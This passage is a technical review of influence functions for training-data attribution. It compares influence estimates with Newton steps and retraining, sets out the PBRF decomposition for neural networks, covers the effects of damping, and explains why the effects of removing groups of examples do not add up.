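To compare the Newton step with the influence estimate, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out both for logistic regression without a penalty. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the best parameters for the whole population have a length that does not grow with d. The labels need not follow a logistic model. The results require both k and d to be well below √n, and they hold up to constants and powers of log n:

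| Distance between parameter vectors | Random removal, on average | Worst-case removal |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n² | (k² + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n² |

These are upper and lower bounds at once, so a better proof could not improve the rates.

The length of the Newton step explains the first row. A single example's gradient has length about √d. Random gradients point in different directions, so the sum of k of them has length about √(kd), not k√d. The curvature of the summed loss is about n, so the step is about √(kd)/n long. Over that distance the Hessian changes by about n times the step length, and the resulting error is about the square of the step length, or kd/n². The gradient left after the step cannot average out to something much smaller, because logistic curvature falls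 as the parameter vector gets longer. An adversary who picks examples with aligned gradients can lengthen the step by up to about k/n, which adds the k² term.

For random removals, dividing the second row by the length of the step gives (k + d)/n, the relative size of the gap between the two estimates. The first term, k/n, is the fraction of the data removed, and so roughly the fraction of the total curvature removed with it. The second term, d/n, is the average leverage. Influence estimates in least squares also fall short by this amount.

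The following figures are for n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 4, without constants or logarithms. Removing four random examples moves the parameters by about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The Newton step's error is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the gap between the Newton and influence estimates is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, roughly five times as large. The influence estimate's error is therefore about four to six times the Newton step's. The older bound, with the penalty set to d/n, is 1,600.

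In this example, the influence estimate is off by about 0.01% of the change and the Newton step by 0.002%. Both estimates are very accurate wherever the theorem applies, because if k and d are well below √n, then (k + d)/n is well below 2/√n. The theorem therefore shows that the Newton step is more accurate in cases where the influence estimate is usually good enough.

For fixed k and d, both errors shrink like 1/n², so their dependence on n does not distinguish the two estimates. The ratio of the gap to the Newton step's error depends on k and d. For random removals it is √(d/k) + √(k/d), which is smallest when k equals d and grows as k/d moves away from 1 in either direction. For worst-case removals, the Newton step has an advantage only while k is well below d. Once k reaches d, the k² terms dominate both rows, and the rates no longer show an advantage for either estimate.

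Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random removals hold until k and d are a constant fraction of n. Under this conjecture, when one example is deleted and d grows in proportion to n, the Newton step's error shrinks like 1/n but the influence estimate's relative error does not vanish, in line with what Zou and colleagues proved for test losses. Cui writes the exact change in parameters as a gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian of the retained data, plus a remainder that also shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This formula leaves out the deleted example's curvature, as a Newton step does, but it is not quite a Newton step because the Hessian is evaluated at the retrained parameters.

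For worst-case removals, they expect an additional error of k²d^(3/2)/n³. An adversary could remove examples that line up with one retained example, pushing the parameters in the direction where that example's curvature changes fastest. The Newton step would then keep its advantage only while k is well below both d and n^(2/3).

They also compared the estimates with full retraining after removing random examples. One test was a simulated logistic regression with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which is outside the theorem's range because √n is 256. The other classified IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative, using fixed text representations from the language model BERT. In both tests, the Newton step was much closer to retraining than the influence estimate, especially when more examples were removed. The IMDB result matters because Gaussian inputs rarely produce single examples with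 unusually high leverage.

### Bounds under other assumptions

Giordano and colleagues bound the error of the influence estimate without going through the Newton step. They measure how far a change in weights shifts the average gradient and the average Hessian anywhere in a bounded set of parameters. If neither shifts by more than δ, and δ is small enough, the error is at most a constant times δ². For k deletions, δ is at most k/n times the size of the largest gradient or Hessian of any single example. The bound holds for every group of k examples.

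Their assumptions are broad. The fitted parameters only have to solve a set of smooth equations, not minimize a loss. Individual gradients may grow without limit as the dataset grows, provided their average square stays bounded, as it does for Gaussian data under squared loss. The constants can be computed from the data at hand.

The theorem requires the Hessian to be invertible throughout the parameter set, and its constant includes the cube of the largest inverse curvature in that set. Restricting logistic regression to a bounded set keeps its curvature positive, but the curvature can still be small. If the log-odds in the ten-outcome example can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the largest inverse curvature is about 150, and its cube is about 3.4 million. The theorem therefore explains why the error vanishes as n grows, but its bound for a given dataset can be far larger than the actual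 error.

Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, avoid a global curvature assumption in another way. They assume pseudo self-concordance, which means that the curvature of an example's loss changes at a rate no greater than a fixed multiple of the curvature itself. The curvature can therefore change only slowly where the loss is nearly flat, and the Hessians at two nearby parameter values differ by at most a factor of two. Least squares meets this condition because its curvature never changes, and logistic regression meets it when the inputs are bounded. Rubinstein and Hopkins also use the theory of pseudo self-concordance in their proof.

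Fisher and colleagues bound a different error, the distance between the influence function computed from a sample and the one for the whole population. Neither involves retraining. With high probability, the square of this distance is within a bound that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size, and grows with the square of an effective dimension. That dimension equals the number of parameters if the model is correct and fitted by maximum likelihood. The bound depends on the lowest curvature only at the population optimum, and only to the first power. Fisher and colleagues also prove a similar result for the subset of a given size with the largest estimated effect.

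An influence function can converge in this sense and still give the wrong removal effect. If we make m copies of each of the ten outcomes and remove half of the positives, which is a tenth of the data, the influence estimate is −0.5 and the removal effect is −0.693 for every m. A larger sample makes the derivative more precise but does not bring it closer to the effect of removing a fixed share of the data.

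The influence estimate and the Newton step both also assume that training has reached a point where the gradients cancel. Giordano and colleagues applied the influence estimate to a model with about 39,000 parameters that clusters genes by how their activity changes in mice infected with influenza. Common optimizers that use only gradients, or build a rough Hessian from them, often stopped while the gradient was still fairly large, and the estimates matched retraining poorly. The match improved considerably after the researchers switched to a Newton-type optimizer that came closer to the minimum.

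## Neural networks with no single retrained solution

If the loss is strongly convex, retraining without an example produces a single possible model. But a neural network's loss usually has many minima, and training often stops before reaching one. Retraining without the example can therefore produce many different models, and the influence formula may be undefined.

### Assumptions that fail

A neural network's parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse by replacing the single trained model with a distribution over nearby parameters. Nearly flat directions are also a problem, because where the curvature is 0.000001, the inverse multiplies the gradient, and any error in it, by a million.

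Curvature can also be negative in some directions. The formula still leads to a point where the gradients cancel, but that point is a maximum along those directions, so training would move away from it. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a curvature of about −5 in a ResNet, a deep image classifier.

They also prove that the derivative does not require convexity. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a small enough change in an example's weight moves that point smoothly, and the influence function gives its rate of movement. But deleting the example entirely may be too large a change. As the weight falls, the curvature in some direction can reach zero and the minimum can disappear, so that training ends at a different point. The influence function at full weight does not predict this jump.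 Even if the stationary point moves smoothly until the weight reaches zero, retraining from scratch may end at a different one.

Early stopping causes a separate problem. If the training examples' gradients don't sum to zero at the trained parameters, any further training changes the model, even if no example has been removed.

### One equation for two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and a squared loss. One training example has zero loss when a + b = 2, and another has zero loss when a = 2. Training on both gives a = 2 and b = 0. Deleting the second example leaves one equation for two parameters, and every point on the line a + b = 2 satisfies it.

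A warm start begins at the trained parameters (2, 0), where the remaining loss is already zero, so the parameters don't change. A cold start from (0, 0) increases a and b equally, because the remaining loss has the same slope in both, and ends at (1, 1). A cold start from (0, 1) ends at (0.5, 1.5). The removal effect on a is therefore 0, −1 or −1.5, depending on where retraining begins. The influence estimate is 0, which matches the warm start.

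The disagreement comes from how the solution changes with the second example's weight. For any positive weight, the only minimum is (2, 0), but at zero weight every point on a line is a minimum. If training lasts a fixed time, the solution changes steeply near zero weight instead of jumping. With a tiny weight on the second example, a cold start first arrives near (1, 1) and then moves slowly towards (2, 0), at a speed proportional to that weight.

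### The first retraining tests

The network experiments from 2020 to 2023 used models that are small by current standards, but they shaped the debate. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian. It had one hidden layer of five units and classified irises by species. They compared influence estimates with the results of warm-start retraining for the test flower with the highest loss. With weight decay (a ridge penalty), the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. In a separate test, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

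For larger image classifiers, they took the 40 training images with the most influence on a test image and retrained without each in turn. Retraining started from the trained parameters and lasted 6% as long as the original training. These are the Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
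|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The small convolutional network is similar to the one in which Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86, but its Spearman correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They were much lower for training images with modest influence than for the most influential ones.

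The ImageNet experiment suggests that these failures come from early stopping. Cold starts landing in a different minimum can't explain them, because the retraining was warm-start. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million images and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images. When they trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without deleting anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million.

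In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the iris experiments 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They blamed the validation procedure for much of the apparent fragility. On MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply during warm-start retraining, which they took as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. Their larger networks still had low correlations, so they disputed only the cause of the mismatch.

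### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch into five parts by changing the retraining problem one step at a time until it becomes the influence estimate. In the table, J is the average loss over all n examples, z is the deleted example, θ⁰ is the initialization and θˢ is the point where training stopped. Each row shows its difference from the row above.

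| Model | Objective to minimize | Start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | J(θ) − L(z, θ)/n | θ⁰ | – |
| Warm start | The same | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Damped warm start | Add (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Replace J(θ) with a penalty on changed predictions | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | Make the network linear in θ, the penalty quadratic in the outputs and L(z, θ) linear in θ | θˢ | Linearization error |
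| Computed estimate | Solve the linearized problem approximately | – | Solver error |

They reserve the word "error" for the last two differences. The three gaps, in their view, separate correct answers to different questions.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Practitioners add a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. The resulting estimate linearly approximates the effect of retraining with an extra term, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², in the objective. This term pulls the parameters towards their trained values θˢ, whereas a ridge penalty pulls them towards zero.

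The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) also removes the effect of training for longer. It is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) [ D₁(θ) + D₂(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ) ] − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term holds the network's predictions on the training data near their current values. If yᵢ is the network's output on example i with parameters θ, and yᵢˢ is its output with θˢ, then

Dᵢ(θ) = Lᵢ(yᵢ) − Lᵢ(yᵢˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(yᵢ − yᵢˢ).

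This is a Bregman divergence, the height of a convex function above its tangent at yᵢˢ. For squared loss it is ½(yᵢ − yᵢˢ)², which is the loss with the label replaced by the trained model's prediction. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those of the trained model. It is never negative and is zero at θˢ.

The second term, −L(z, θ)/n, cancels the deleted example's share of the training loss, so it falls as the loss on that example rises. The third term is the damping penalty. Without the second term, θˢ would minimize the objective even if training had stopped early, so all movement away from θˢ comes from the deletion.

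If the model is linear in its parameters and fully trained, the tangent terms in the Bregman divergences cancel across the dataset, and the average divergence equals J up to a constant. With λ = 0, the PBRF is then the same as ordinary retraining. The PBRF differs from retraining when the model is a neural network, when training stops early, or when the damping λ is positive.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the last two differences. Full training reaches 4, and deleting the 10 lowers that to 2. Suppose training stops early, at 3:

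| Procedure starting from 3 | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Train to the end on all four numbers | 4 | +1 |
| Train to the end without the 10 | 2 | −1 |
| PBRF, λ = 0 | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| Influence estimate, λ = 0 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| PBRF, λ = 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Influence estimate, λ = 0.5 | 1.83 | −1.17 |

Warm-start retraining gives −1 because the extra training raises the result by 1 and the deletion lowers it by 2. The PBRF leaves out the extra training, but its result is below −2 because the 10 has a larger gradient at 3 than at 4. The influence estimate with λ = 0 is three quarters of the PBRF because the 10 has a leverage of a quarter. This is the same shortfall as in a fully trained model.

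### How closely the estimates match the PBRF

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network on all the data and then deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. Cold-start retraining started from the base network's initialization and followed its batch order for as long as the base training had lasted. The other procedures started from θˢ and ran for half as many epochs as the base training. For the influence estimates, they replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network itself and so never has negative eigenvalues.

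The first test compared the networks' outputs on the training data. These are the average distances between successive steps:

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network (MLP), FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
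| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In the three networks, the gaps are far larger than the errors. The warm-start gap is large even though the cold start shared the base network's initialization and early batches. When Basu and colleagues compared retraining from scratch with retraining from the trained parameters, the results were similar, so the size of this gap depends on the model and the training procedure.

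The second test correlated the influence estimates of changes in test loss with the changes under each procedure. These are the Pearson correlations on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The negative correlations don't show that the estimates reliably point the wrong way. With 20 deletions, a correlation smaller than about 0.44 in either direction is hard to tell from zero, and an appendix to the same paper gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the MLP's cold start. Random examples are also a harder test than the highly influential ones Basu and colleagues chose, because most random examples have tiny effects.

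The match with the PBRF is strong but not uniform. For LeNet, the Spearman correlation is only 0.52, although the Pearson correlation is 0.93. The linearization and solver errors are small compared with the gaps, but deleting one example changes the PBRF very little, so even a small error can put the examples in the wrong order.

Bae and colleagues then varied the MLP's architecture and training. Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, consistent with other evidence that wider networks behave more linearly. Basu and colleagues found that width lowers the correlation with retraining, but the two results are compatible because that correlation also depends on the gaps. Depth had no strong effect. More training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences by making the objective closer to strictly convex.

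Deleting more of the data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. Therefore, although influence estimates closely match the PBRF for single deletions, they do not for large groups.

### What damping changes

In a direction with curvature s, damping multiplies the influence estimate by s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.001, the value in most of these experiments, the estimate keeps 99% of the movement where the curvature is 0.1, half where it is 0.001, and 1% where it is 0.00001. Damping stabilizes the calculation, but it also nearly eliminates movement in flat directions, where retrained networks can differ most. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the solver and linearization errors and widened the proximity gap.

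Damping can also fail to fix negative curvature. In the ResNet of Schioppa and colleagues, the damping λ would have to exceed 5 to make every curvature positive. That much damping would shrink the movement in a direction with curvature 0.1 to about a fiftieth of its undamped size. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this problem because it has no negative curvature, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

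Some damping may bring the estimate closer to the result of actual training. Bae and colleagues note that, for quadratic losses, stopping early has a similar effect to penalizing distance from the starting parameters. In a direction with curvature s, gradient descent from a warm start covers a fraction 1 − e^(−sT) of the distance to the new minimum, where T is the number of steps times the learning rate. With damping λ, the estimate covers a fraction s/(s + λ). If T = 1/λ, the two fractions are close for both very steep and very flat directions. Damping of 0.001 therefore roughly corresponds to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

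This may explain why damping often improves predictions of real retraining. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) scored influence estimates against 50 models retrained on subsets of the data. In one test, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score. The score often peaked at an intermediate λ, and the best settings differed between datasets and models. They also proposed a way to choose λ without retraining. But the λ that orders subsets best may still shrink the predicted effects far below their true size.

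### How long the predictions last

Schioppa and colleagues looked at how the mismatch develops during training. They compared two runs with the same starting point and batches, one on the original loss and one on a loss that differs by a small amount ε. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, their bound is

distance between the runs ≤ CεS(1 + e^(2AS)),

where C limits how much the change in the loss alters its gradient and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. Each step changes the starting point of the next, so a small early difference can grow exponentially.

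To check this, they continued training BERT on movie-review sentiment and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with extra weight on 16 training examples. After a rapid initial phase, the distance did grow exponentially. For BERT, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001 and a growth rate of 100, the distance doubles about every 700 steps.

They then reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and measured the loss on 16 test examples after every training step. For BERT, the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in loss was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of briefly continuing training with a changed loss, but not the effect of retraining from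 scratch.

The experiment changed the example's weight by much more than a deletion would. It subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss at every step, whereas each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a weight of only 1/50,000 in the average loss. If the batch loss was an average, as is usual, this removed about 500 times the image's normal weight. The experiment shows that influence predictions can quickly lose accuracy even when both runs use the same batches, but this might take longer for a true deletion.

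### Whether the PBRF is the right target

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, so they are not necessarily fragile. They argue that the usual applications do not need exact retraining. In one test, they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in an MNIST subset and ranked all the images by the PBRF's estimate of each image's effect on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images.

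Later work often adopts this view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions behind influence functions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) treats it as the quantity that group influence approximates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as an exact influence for the PBRF. The formula is exact for the derivative, but its estimate of the effect of a finite deletion still has linearization error.

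The objection is that the PBRF no longer describes the model that would exist if the example had never been in the data. Sindlinger and colleagues list this shift among the theoretical limits of influence functions. The PBRF starts from a network that has already learned from the example and penalizes large departures from that network. If the example helped form a feature early in training, and other examples now sustain that feature, the PBRF can keep it even though training from scratch without the example might never have produced it. Finding wrong labels does not test this, because a method can flag an example as unusual without predicting what its removal would do. A correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF is evidence that the approximation is good, but it doesn't establish whether a model trained without a certain document would have given the same answer.

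Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend a closer link between influence functions and deletion in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They argue that leave-one-out comparisons often fail because random variation between training runs hides the small effect of one example. They also prove, without assuming convexity, that the derivative of a long training run converges to the influence formula plus a component in the flat directions. The proof assumes that training converges quickly enough to local minima. It does not cover full deletion of an example, or runs that end at saddle points, where they expect the derivative to grow without limit.

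Another experiment by Bae and colleagues supports a limited form of this link. They continued training the same network twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels much of the effect of training for longer without using the PBRF's penalties. For MLPs on four datasets, with the ordinary Hessian, the Pearson correlations with influence estimates were:

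| Dataset | Warm start alone | Difference between two warm starts | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Much of the disagreement with warm-start retraining therefore came from the extra training rather than a failure to predict the effect of the deletion. But both runs started from a network that had already trained on the example, so the improvement does not extend to cold-start deletion.

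## Why the effects of removed examples do not add up

Most of the network experiments above deleted one example at a time, but many questions about deletion concern a group, such as everything one contributor wrote or all the records from one hospital. The usual influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This takes little computation because the same estimates can be reused for any group. But the actual effects of removal don't add up this way, so the sum can be badly wrong even if each example's estimate is exact.

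### Why the group estimate is a sum

For a group, the formula uses the sum of the members' gradients in place of a single gradient:

influence estimate = (1/n) H(1)⁻¹ [sum of ∇L(z, θ(1)) over the group].

*Groups Don't Move as One* points out that the influence estimate for a group is additive because it multiplies every member's gradient by the same inverse Hessian. Removing the group also removes its contribution to the Hessian, so the matrix that converts a member's gradient into a parameter change depends on which other examples are removed with it.

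Effects can also fail to add up because the target function is curved. If removing two examples moves a parameter by a and b, a squared error changes partly in proportion to (a + b)², which includes a cross term 2ab that neither removal produces alone.

The sum also hides differences within the group. A sum near zero can mean that each member has little effect, or that large opposing effects cancel. *Groups Don't Move as One* reports that the sum tends to be less accurate, measured against the PBRF, when the members' estimates vary more.

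### Removing two points from the regression

The five-point regression fits a line through the origin to x = 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and y = 1, 1, 1, 3, 7, with a slope of 1.7. Removing the fourth and fifth points together leaves three points at (1, 1), so the slope falls by 0.7, to 1. The two influence estimates predict a fall of only 0.065 + 0.04 = 0.105. The exact effects of removing each point alone add up to 0.268, still far below 0.7.

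The correct change follows from the combined leverage of the two points. Together they supply 1 + 16 = 17 of the 20 units of curvature, a share of 0.85, so removing them leaves 0.15. The influence estimate, −0.105, divides the group's gradient by the full curvature. Dividing by the remaining curvature instead gives the true change, −0.105/0.15 = −0.7. Correcting each point separately divides its estimate by 0.95 or 0.2, as if the other point were still in the training set.

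Residuals show the same thing. Each row below gives the change in slope as −(1 × fourth residual + 4 × fifth residual)/20, and only the residuals differ:

| Fit that supplies the residuals | Fourth point | Fifth point | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.105 |
| For each point, the other four | 1.37 | 1 | −0.268 |
| The first three points | 2 | 3 | −0.7 |

The effect of removing a point therefore depends on which other points have already been removed. Removing the fourth point lowers the slope by 0.068 if the fifth is present and by 0.5 if it isn't.

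More accurate estimates for single points can even make the group estimate worse. Removing the first three points and the fifth leaves only (1, 3), so the slope rises by 1.3. The influence estimates for these points add up to 0.065, which is far too small but has the right sign. The exact effects of removing each point alone add up to −0.09, which has the wrong sign.

Hu and colleagues give the general formula for least squares. Let X contain the removed inputs as rows, let e list their residuals in the full fit, and let M = XA⁻¹Xᵀ. The diagonal of M holds the leverages. The other entries are cross-leverages, each of which measures how much the prediction at one removed point rises when another's label rises by 1. The parameters change by

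−A⁻¹Xᵀ(I − M)⁻¹e.

Replacing (I − M)⁻¹ with the identity matrix gives the summed influence estimates. Setting only the cross-leverages to zero gives the summed exact single removals. For the fourth and fifth points, the cross-leverage is 4/20 = 0.2. The determinant of I − M is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.15, which is the share of curvature that remains after both points are removed.

With more than one parameter, removing two points can also have less effect than removing one of them. For example, a line with an intercept, fitted to heights 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, predicts 0.6 at x = 0.5. Removing the rightmost point raises this prediction by 0.45 and removing the leftmost raises it by 0.15, but removing both raises it by only 0.4. When only the rightmost point is removed, the leftmost tilts the line upward, and the prediction rises above 1, its value when both are removed. Hu and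 colleagues call this smaller combined effect cancellation, and the opposite case, in which the group's effect far exceeds the sum of the individual effects, amplification.

### Redundant and complementary examples

Duplicates are the simplest case of amplification. Adding a second copy of (4, 7) to the five-point regression makes the slope 1.722. Removing one copy lowers the slope by 0.022, because the other keeps the line close to where it was. Removing both lowers it by 0.222, ten times as much. Hu and colleagues prove that removing all c copies of a point with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio is greater than c, and it grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage ch approaches 1.

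Martin, Roberts and Zheng (2010) note that single-deletion diagnostics can miss unusual points when there are several of them, a problem statisticians call masking. To address this, they repeat the diagnostics on versions of the data with two or three points already removed, and count how often each remaining point stands out.

When training examples are redundant, the effect of removing any one of them can be exactly zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes clustered data in which one point is enough to cover its cluster. If every cluster has at least two points, removing a whole cluster has an effect even though removing any one point has none. The Shapley value, which averages a point's effect over all orders in which the data could arrive, instead divides each cluster's value equally among its points.

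Near-duplicates in a classifier's training data can make a record almost redundant. In a 64-model test in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), the training data contained eight close variants of a record. Including the record itself had almost no further effect on accuracy or on the margin in favor of the correct class, either for that record or for 16 similar held-out examples. Including it did raise the margin when the variants resembled it less closely. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains that near-duplicates can reduce a record's measured influence on itself, because they are likely to be in the training data whether or not the record is.

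Examples can also be complementary, meaning that they are useful only together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes questions that a model can answer only if it has trained on certain datasets. With two datasets, the removal effects on accuracy (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise) are:

| The model needs | Remove the first | Remove the second | Sum | Remove both |
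|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either dataset | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both datasets | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The sum of the single-removal effects is too small for redundant datasets and too large for complementary ones. Measuring single removals more precisely would not correct this, because every entry in the table is already exact.

The same paper tests how much this matters in transformers trained from scratch on subsets of 24 groups of data. Each question chains three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups that teach the same relation are redundant, while groups that teach different ones are complementary. A predictor that allows for interactions had 89% less squared error than an additive one fitted to the same retraining results. The gain was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned a model on factual associations, with R² rising from 0.579 to 0.668.

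Labels also affect whether similar examples are redundant. For binary logistic regression, Heo and colleagues expand the target function to second order and find that two examples with similar inputs are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. Similar examples with the same label mostly provide the same evidence, but a pair with different labels helps locate the boundary between the classes.

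### Adding examples instead of removing them

Adding duplicates to the training data reverses the direction of the error. The first four points of the regression give a slope of 1.5. The influence estimate for adding (4, 7) is a rise of 1, but the slope rises by only 0.2 because the new point adds 16 to the existing curvature of 4. Adding two copies doubles the estimate to 2, while the true rise is 0.222. Parameters move more easily when curvature is lower, so summing influence estimates for redundant examples underestimates the effect of removing them and overestimates the effect of adding them.

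This matters when people use influence estimates to choose training data. The examples with the highest scores tend to resemble one another, so a subset of top scorers can contain a lot of repeated information. Heo and colleagues chose top-scoring subsets of 5,000 candidate images from MNIST and FashionMNIST and retrained a small network on each subset. The small subsets came from only a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on random subsets.

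They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. Additive selection averaged 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. On GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, additive selection scored 19 and random selection scored 47. A version of the method that penalizes overlap averaged 66.9, which suggests that redundancy caused much of the shortfall.

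### Random groups and coherent groups

Summed estimates work much better for random groups. If examples far outnumber parameters, a random tenth of the data supplies roughly a tenth of the curvature in every direction. Removing it leaves nine tenths, so the true effect is about 1/0.9, or 1.11, times the summed estimate. This factor is the same for all random groups of the same size, so it doesn't change their ranking. The gradients in a random group also partly cancel, so removing the group moves the parameters little and hardly changes the curvature of the remaining data.

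A coherent group, whose members resemble one another, can supply most of the curvature in a few directions while making up a tiny share of the data. Suppose a word appears in only ten of a million documents, equally often in each. Each of the ten supplies a tenth of the curvature for the word's coefficient, so removing one has a moderate effect. Removing all ten leaves no data on that coefficient, but the influence estimate is still the sum of ten moderate effects.

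### Tests on 1,700 groups

Koh and colleagues set out to make influence estimates fail by removing large, coherent groups. The high rank correlations mentioned earlier came from these tests, which used logistic regressions on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
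| Dogfish | Distinguish dogs from fish in images | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 |

They built seven kinds of group:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- examples from a cluster of similar inputs
- examples from a cluster of similar gradients
- random examples from one class
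- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with large positive influence on a test example's loss
- examples with large negative influence on that loss

The first five kinds contributed 100 groups each. The last two each contributed 100 groups for each of six test examples, for a total of 1,700 groups per dataset. MNIST had slightly fewer because its classes are too small for the largest single-class groups. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and the researchers retrained the model once without each group.

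They compared estimated and actual effects on three target functions: the model's linear score for a test example, the loss on that example, and the self-loss, which is the total loss on the removed examples. Self-loss estimates are not additive, because the target changes with the group. The Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 cover all three functions.

The estimates were consistently too small, except for groups with negative influence on the test loss. The exception arises because the test loss curves upward, so its true change is higher than the linear estimate whichever way the parameters move. This adds to the underestimate when the loss rises, but counteracts it when the loss falls and can even reverse it. This happened in the four-number example, where the estimated change in test loss was −4.5 and the actual change was −4.

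The ranking also held for naturally occurring groups. The CDR training labels came from 28 rules that a program derived from people's written explanations of how they labeled examples. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing each rule's examples was 1. For MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written with the help of 380 crowdworkers, the correlation for removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test text.

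### Splitting the error at the Newton step

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues split the error in two:

removal effect − influence estimate = (removal effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − influence estimate).

The first difference arises because the curvature of the retained data changes as the parameters move. It was very small on most of the datasets, though larger on Diabetes. Most of the error therefore comes from the second difference, which for a linear target is due entirely to the curvature lost when the group is removed.

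In a direction where the removed group supplies a share s of the total curvature (training loss plus penalty), the Newton step is 1/(1 − s) times as long as the influence estimate. The penalty limits this factor because removing the group leaves the penalty's curvature in place. If σ is the largest curvature of the summed training loss and λ is the curvature of the penalty, the factor is at most 1 + σ/λ.

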